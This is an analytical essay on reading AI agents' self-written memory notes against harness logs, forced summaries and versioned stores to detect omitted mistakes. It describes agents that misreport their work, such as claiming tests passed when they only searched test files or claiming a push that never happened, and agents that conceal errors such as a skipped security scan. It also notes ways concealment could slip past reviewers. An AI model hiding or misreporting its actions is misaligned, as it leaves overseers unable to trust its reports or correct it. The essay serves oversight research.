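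An operator could use a similar arrangement for memory by collecting a separate report at the end of each session and never grading the notes. The reports would be evidence of what the agent did, but poor evidence of its priorities, because training rewards the admissions directly. The notes may also become less informative, even if they are never graded. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that training pressure can have this effect on a model's written reasoning even when the reward applies only to the final output.

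### What is hard to hide

Some evidence should survive even if the agent chooses every note with a reader in mind. An agent that starts each session with a fresh context can't continue a plan unless something outside the context preserves it. If it is moving the payments program to a new database over five sessions, it has to find out in the second session what it did in the first. The same applies to a plan its user would dislike. So if later sessions are clearly carrying out a shared plan and the memory store contains no trace of it, the reader should look for another record.

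This argument fails if the agent can finish its plan within one session, or if the plan is stored somewhere the reader hasn't searched, such as the repositories where agents in the AI Village kept most of their notes. It also doesn't apply to dispositions of the model itself. If training made a model indifferent to skipped scans, it will be indifferent in every session, even without a note.

The reader also has to recognise the plan. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave agents undesirable values. The agents often carried those values forward in their notes, and a reviewer who saw only the notes missed many of these cases.

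Hiding useful information can also make an agent perform worse. Suppose the payments agent accidentally deletes a test database. A note about this would save the next session 3 points of effort, but the agent leaves it out and uses the space for a line worth 1 point. If the reader can rule out innocent reasons for the omission, it shows that hiding the accident was worth at least 2 points to the agent. This is another case of revealed preference, measured by the performance the agent gives up.

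An experimenter can check how much the missing line hurts the agent's later work by comparing sessions with and without it, but small effects take many sessions to detect. If the line raises the success rate from 70% to 80%, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards takes about 290 sessions of each kind.

Leaving an embarrassing fact out of memory doesn't hurt later sessions if they don't need it or can easily find it elsewhere. Many embarrassing facts are of no use later, for example that the agent guessed a figure in a report it has already delivered. Even when the omission does hurt later sessions, it doesn't matter to an agent that doesn't care how they perform. An agent can also sometimes save only the useful part, as in "rebuild the test database before running the tests", which helps the next session without revealing who deleted the database.

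A more direct test is to run many copies of the same session, telling half of the agents that the user will review their notes and the other half that the user won't. Both statements can be true, even though the experimenter reads all the notes. Some differences would be innocent, since people explain more when writing for a stranger. Recording a fact only when the user will look suggests that the agent wants to inform or impress the user. It would be more worrying if agents omitted a fact that later sessions need when the user will look, but recorded it otherwise. If nothing changes, the agent may be ignoring its audience, or it may not believe what the experimenter told it.

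### What silence implies

Under some conditions, a reader can learn a lot from what a sender leaves out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which senders can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, analysed verifiable disclosure using the example of a seller of boxed apples.

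Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller may state any true minimum. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. With no label, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller knows this and discloses the exact number.

The argument can be applied to an agent that is required to run ten checks. If it ran all ten, it has every reason to record that. A missing record then suggests nine checks at most, so an agent that ran nine will also want to record its number. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until only an agent that ran none has nothing to gain by recording its number. A reader should therefore assume that an agent that records nothing ran no checks.

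This works only if several conditions hold. Grossman assumes that statements are truthful, that buyers can verify them afterwards at no cost, and that buyers know the seller is informed. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result, which he calls "extreme skepticism", when communication is costless and the decision maker can detect that someone has withheld information. A log could make the statements in an agent's notes verifiable. The agent must also want to look good to the reader and expect the reader to draw these conclusions.

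When an agent's memory is limited, it can't disclose something without giving up space for something else. An agent with room for one more line may leave out a good record of its checks because something else is more useful, so its silence is weaker evidence that it has something to hide.

Doubt about what the sender knows also weakens the argument. Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, shows that it leads to partial disclosure, because managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news. To put numbers on this, suppose the quality of an agent's work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the reader thinks that the agent knows the quality with probability *p*. An informed agent stays silent when the quality is below

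*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The agent can hide the worst 24% of outcomes if *p* is 0.9, and the worst 41% if *p* is 0.5. As *p* approaches 1, this share falls to 0 and the agent discloses everything. The reader of a memory store should therefore first find out whether the agent knew it had skipped the scan.

Readers don't always draw the right conclusion, even when the conditions hold. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they got repeated feedback. A person reading a memory file that mentions no problems could easily make the same mistake.

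Grossman's argument supports conclusions about the missing fact much more strongly than conclusions about the sender's character. If an agent's notes list nine of the ten checks and omit the scan, its user has good reason to suspect that the scan didn't run, and can run it. The user would need more evidence to conclude that the agent meant to hide this.

US courts make a similar distinction when one side in a lawsuit loses electronic records. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains the federal rule that took effect that December. Several appeals courts had previously let juries presume that missing evidence was unfavourable even if it was destroyed only through negligence. For electronic records, the new rule allows that presumption only under four conditions, each of which has a rough equivalent for a memory store.

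| Condition in the rule | Question for a memory store |
| --- | --- |
| The party had a duty to preserve the record | Did the agent's instructions require it to record skipped checks? |
| The party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it | Did the agent have enough space and a working memory tool? |
| Nobody can restore or replace the record | Is the fact missing from every other source? |
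| The party intended to deprive the other side of the record | Did the agent leave the fact out to keep it from a reader? |

The comparison fits a deleted note better than one the agent never wrote, since the rule is about records that once existed. A court that can recover the record doesn't need to presume what it contained, and neither does a reader who finds the skipped scan in a log. But the third condition works slightly differently for an agent, because its attempt to hide a fact could still be evidence about its priorities even after the reader learns that fact.

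The last condition, intent, is the hardest to establish, because the reader of a memory store usually hopes to infer it from the omission itself. *Rule 37(e)* requires a finding of intent before anyone may presume that the missing information was unfavourable, so a reader who follows the rule needs evidence beyond the missing note. One kind it mentions is a party's past conduct. If the party knew of a separate obligation to keep such records and customarily honoured it, an exception may suggest that it acted deliberately. A reader would have similar grounds to suspect an agent that recorded its last twenty skipped checks but left out only the one that exposed customers' passwords.

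## Comparing the agent's notes with records the harness keeps

A reader can see from the log whether an agent ran a check, instead of inferring it from what the agent's notes leave out. In the payments project, the log lists every command the agent ran, and the scan isn't among them. Some harnesses could also produce a third record, a forced summary, by making the agent fill in fixed fields such as "errors made" at the end of each session.

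| | Self-directed notes | Complete log | Forced summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events | Only what the agent chose to save | Every action the agent took through the harness | The agent's answers to the questions on the form |
| Priorities | What the agent saves when it has to choose | What the agent does | Mainly whether the agent is candid when asked |
| What the next session will act on | Good evidence if the harness loads the notes | Weak evidence unless the session searches the log | Good evidence if the harness passes the summary on |
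| Who can distort it | The agent, its users, and anyone whose text it reads | Whoever runs the harness, and software faults | The agent, and whoever designs the form |
| Cost to store and read | Low | High | Low, plus the tokens to fill it in |

### How the notes and the log differ

The log is the best evidence of events because the agent doesn't write it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the logs of real coding sessions with the agents' final reports to users, to measure how much the reports leave out. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about 9% of the actions.

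Much of this is ordinary brevity, but some reports were wrong. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, though its log contained no push.

The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). An agent that planned to run the scan and then skipped it might therefore describe the session as if it had kept to the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't infer intent to deceive, and training a model to write coherent accounts might be enough to produce the pattern. Their evidence comes from messages to users, and memory notes may be more or less accurate than those messages.

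An error can disappear from an agent's notes for purely mechanical reasons. *AMBER* (2026) examines agents that overwrite their memory at every step. When the environment rejected an invalid action, the error message was still in memory two steps later in 26% of runs, and five steps later in 0.8%. If an error is missing from this kind of memory, we can infer almost nothing about whether the agent cared about it.

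Logs have gaps too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in which the software suppressed an error from an outside service. Every task failed, but the log still looked plausible. A log can also show that a fact was in front of the agent, but not that the agent noticed it. Recorded reasoning might help, but only 11% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any, and the typical passage was 40 characters long.

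The notes are usually a better guide than the harness's records to what the next session will act on. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave agents short lessons from earlier tasks, with links to the full records. In three simulated text worlds, the agents opened those records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% of runs on hard ones, and relied on the lessons in the rest.

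*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which an agent writes a script to check whether a service is working and saves a note on how to use it. In a later session, the agent follows the note and exposes login credentials. To test whether memory causes such failures, the researchers give an agent the same request with and without a saved copy of its memory.

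### What a forced summary adds

If an agent leaves the skipped scan out of its notes, it may have lacked space, or its template may have had no place for mistakes. Including a field for mistakes rules out both explanations. If the agent then writes "none", it has made a false statement, unless it didn't know about the skipped scan or didn't consider it an error. A more specific field, such as "required checks not run", makes that last explanation less plausible.

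Suppose 10% of agents are badly motivated, as in the earlier example, and the form increases disclosure from 80% to 95% among well-meaning agents and from 20% to 40% among badly motivated ones. If the log shows a mistake and the form says "none", the chance that the agent is badly motivated is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

It was 31% when a record was missing from the agent's own notes. The form would be less useful if the badly motivated agent imitated the others.

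The form is less useful for learning what an agent considers worth mentioning. An agent that cares about skipped scans and one that merely answers questions truthfully would fill in the field the same way. The harness should therefore collect the agent's own notes before presenting the form. If the agent saw the form first, it might leave the skipped scan out of its notes because the form already covered it.

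The evidence on forced summaries is mostly about whether they help the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent? (2026)* tests something similar, a status ledger that the agent writes itself and nobody verifies. Qwen3-235B attempted two versions of a task, with 128 episodes each. Compared with the raw transcript, the ledger raised success from 38% to 70% in one version and from 50% to 79% in the other. Omissions fell from 35 to 4 and from 24 to 12. An agent therefore has a practical reason to keep such a ledger accurate, at least for the facts it needs to finish the task, but less reason to be accurate about a mistake that no longer affects the work.

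### Why the log and notes together are more informative

Let *H* be the history of a session, θ the agent's priorities and ε random variation. The notes *M* are then

*M* = *f*(*H*, θ, ε)

For simplicity, this leaves out the agent's beliefs, costs and habits. A reader who has only the notes must consider every history that could have produced them:

*P*(*M* | θ) = Σ *P*(*H* | θ) × *P*(*M* | *H*, θ)

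where the sum runs over the possible histories. If the notes don't mention a skipped scan, the agent may have skipped it and left that out, or it may have run the scan and had nothing to report.

A complete log *L* shows which of these happened, so the reader can use

*P*(*L*, *M* | θ) = *P*(*L* | θ) × *P*(*M* | *L*, θ)

The harness's log records what the agent did, and the agent's notes record what it chose to save afterwards. The log also shows what the agent could have saved but didn't, which is usually the hardest part of establishing that a note was a real choice.

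The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that if discarding details or adding noise can turn one source of information into another, the first is at least as useful as the second for every decision. A reader with both the log and the notes can ignore either one, so the pair is at least as informative as either alone.

Suppose half of all agents care about skipped scans and record 80% of them, while the other half don't care and record 20%. Each kind skips the scan in a quarter of its sessions. Two sessions end with the same note, which contains only the test command.

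| What happened | Chance that the agent is unconcerned, from the notes | Chance from the notes and the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent skipped the scan and didn't record it | 54% | 80% |
| The agent ran the scan and had no error to record | 54% | 50% |

A reader who has only the notes would be slightly suspicious of both agents, and equally so. After also checking the log, the reader has good reason to suspect the first agent and none to suspect the second.

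Blackwell's result assumes that the reader makes the best use of both records and that reading them takes no effort. It also compares fixed sets of records, but agents may write different notes once they know that later sessions can search a log. The notes and log together are still at least as informative as the log alone, but the notes may reveal less than they would if there were no log.

### Measuring what the notes add

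Logged actions also reveal priorities, so someone who has the log may learn little more from the notes. Suppose unconcerned agents skip the scan in 40% of sessions and concerned agents in 10%, with the same recording rates as before. If the log shows a skipped scan, the chance that the agent is unconcerned is 80% from the log alone. It rises to 94% if the notes don't mention the scan and falls to 50% if they do.

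In this example, the log reduces the reader's uncertainty about the agent by about 0.09 bits per session on average, and the notes reduce it by another 0.05. But a reader who guesses each agent's kind from one session will be right 65% of the time with or without the notes, because the notes never make a different guess more likely to be right. The notes would matter to an operator who restricts an agent only when at least 90% sure that it is unconcerned, because the log alone never gives that much confidence.

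The general measure of the notes' contribution is

uncertainty about θ given *L* − uncertainty about θ given *L* and *M*

Researchers could estimate how much the notes add to the logs by adapting the proposed experiment with 30 separately trained agents. One group of readers would get only the logs, and another would get both the logs and the notes. If the second group did no better, the notes would add nothing those readers could use.

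### Designs that keep both

Some memory systems let the agent organise its notes while the harness preserves the original records. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, November 2026) describes one such system, SoMem, which saves each interaction as a source record that the agent can't change. The agent groups the information into topic documents, and each statement has a footnote with its date and a link to the source. Before SoMem accepts an edit, it checks that the sources are unchanged and that the links work, but it doesn't check that the agent's summary is true or complete.

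Fu and colleagues tested what each layer contributes by using the same memory to answer 1,540 questions about long conversations and removing one layer at a time.

| What the model could read | All questions | Questions about one fact | Questions that combine facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic documents and source records | 89.0% | 94.5% | 83.3% |
| Source records without topic documents | 86.0% | 92.5% | 77.0% |
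| Topic documents without source records | 80.3% | 83.4% | 83.0% |

This fits Blackwell's result, though the questions were about the conversations, not the agent's priorities. The original records kept details that the summaries had lost, and the topic documents helped the model combine facts from different places. The links also let someone studying the agent easily open the source of a statement and see what the agent left out.

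Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links a short lesson, an explanation of why the task succeeded or failed, and the complete record. A model writes the explanations using different templates for successes and failures, so they resemble forced summaries. The same agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 when it could also consult the explanations and records.

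The links are especially useful when a lesson is wrong. Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which agents failed with memory on tasks they had solved three times without it. Across the memory systems they compared, 52% of the failures came from following a memory, most often one that was wrong. For example, one rule was that a household task ended once an object was beside a lit lamp, although the original record contradicted this.

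Jayaram and colleagues report that their system silently lost the provenance of some lessons when it consolidated its memory. A reader would then have those lessons and the logs but no easy way to tell which session each lesson came from.

Versioned memory stores preserve the history of an agent's notes. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one for Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers. Every change to a note creates a new version that nobody can alter, and the versions remain after someone deletes the note. Developers can also edit notes directly, but each version identifies who made the change, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*.

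If the payments agent had saved a line about the skipped scan and later deleted it, the version history would show both actions. If the agent had never written the line, the history would contain no trace of it, and a reader would need the session's event stream, which includes the agent's tool calls and their results, to notice the omission. The event stream also shows which notes the agent opened in a later session, but not whether it followed them.

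A store can hold 2,000 notes of up to 100 kB each, or about 200 MB of text. An agent will therefore rarely have to drop one note to save another, so its saved notes will rarely show which information it ranks higher.

### Does managing its own memory help an agent?

Results so far are mixed on whether agents do better with fixed rules for what to keep. If they did, developers would have good reason to use those rules, and readers would lose the evidence that an agent's choices provide.

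Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports an internal test of complex searches. Automatically clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool brought the improvement to 39%, so the memory tool accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors with agents that use memory, but this doesn't show how the agents would have done with a memory that the harness managed.

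Zhang makes that comparison more directly on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The fixed method keeps summaries of all earlier attempts or a sample of them. In the other method, a language model decides which summaries to keep.

| Model | No memory | Summaries kept by a fixed rule | Summaries chosen by a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 18 | 44–51 | 40–41 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 39 | 41–63 | 49–50 |

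For GPT-5.4-Mini, every version of the fixed method did better than the model's selection. For GPT-5-Mini, whether the fixed method did better depended on how many summaries it used. Either kind of memory was better than none.

*AMBER* also supports keeping old entries. Its agent, which only adds to its memory, repeated a rejected action 1.29 times on average, compared with 1.95 for an agent that overwrites its memory. The overwriting agent repeated the action at least six times in 15% of cases, compared with 3% for *AMBER*'s agent. This is evidence against constant overwriting more than against letting an agent manage its own memory, since an agent could choose its own notes and never delete them.

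SoMem scored higher than the other memory systems that Fu and colleagues tested, even though its selective organising might seem risky. It also scored higher than giving the model the complete conversations, 89.0% to 84.2%. Since SoMem keeps the originals, a bad summary doesn't destroy the information. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* for a stronger separation, in which a system outside the agent checks each change for consistency before storing it. Their proposal is conceptual. Such checks would give the harness a larger role in what the notes contain, so a reader would need a record of rejected changes to see what the agent had tried to save.

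More memory isn't always better. Jayaram and colleagues found that the right amount depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks when it received all 191 lessons from earlier work, but one well-supported lesson backfired. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that agents broke safety rules more often with memory than without it, and tended to do so more as harmless interactions accumulated. A complete history may be useful to a human reviewer even if the agent works more safely with only part of it.

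### Privacy, deletion and reviewers' time

A complete log can contain passwords, health details and anything else that users type or the agent reads, so shorter records expose less. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted made-up secret codes in 500 chat histories and then tried to get agents to reveal them. The attempts succeeded about 70% of the time when the memory held the original messages, and a little under 30% of the time when it held only summaries of key facts. With summaries, the agents were only 4 or 5 percentage points worse at answering ordinary questions about the user.

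Summaries make deletion harder. In a smaller test of 50 histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the original messages but left the summaries. The secret codes were still recoverable in about 20% of cases, roughly the same as with no deletion. When the researchers also rewrote, removed or redacted the summaries, the figure fell to zero. They counted only exact copies of the codes, so an ordinary personal fact might survive in a paraphrase without being counted.

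An operator who deletes personal information therefore has to trace it through the logs, notes and forced summaries. The links in a system such as SoMem could help. Deletion can also mislead anyone interpreting the notes, because a fact removed at a user's request could look like one the agent chose to omit. Claude Managed Agents lets developers redact the content of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. A reader can then see that a person removed something, but not what it was.

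Reviewers' time may be a tighter limit than storage. If each item takes 20 seconds to check, a median log of 59 actions takes about 20 minutes, and a report with four claims takes less than a minute and a half. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents with spot checks and rough judgements instead of full reviews. They also cite user studies in which an interface designed to help people find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

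Another model could do some of the reading, but it may accept claims that the logs don't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, judge whether logs supported agents' claims. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person checking the same logs accepted 36%. Simple searches are more dependable for some claims. For example, if an agent writes in its summary that the tests passed, a program can search the log for a command that runs them.

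Reviewers can use the notes and forced summaries to decide which logs to read first, but they should also read some at random. Otherwise, they will rarely check the logs of an agent that never reports a problem. If 5% of sessions contain an unrecorded error, a random sample of 60 logs has a 95% chance of including at least one of those sessions.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law published on 24 July 2026, postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

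| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those listed in Annex III, including systems for employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those covered by Annex I, which are products or safety components of products under EU product laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act also sets a minimum period for keeping the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describes a similar duty for providers, which develop the systems or have them developed.

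Many agents with memory stores, probably including ordinary coding assistants, won't be high-risk systems. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't require anyone to preserve the agent's notes or their earlier versions. Claude Managed Agents guarantees to keep most old versions for only 30 days, although it keeps recent versions longer. An operator who wants to compare six months of logs with the notes from the same period should therefore export the old versions before the service deletes them.
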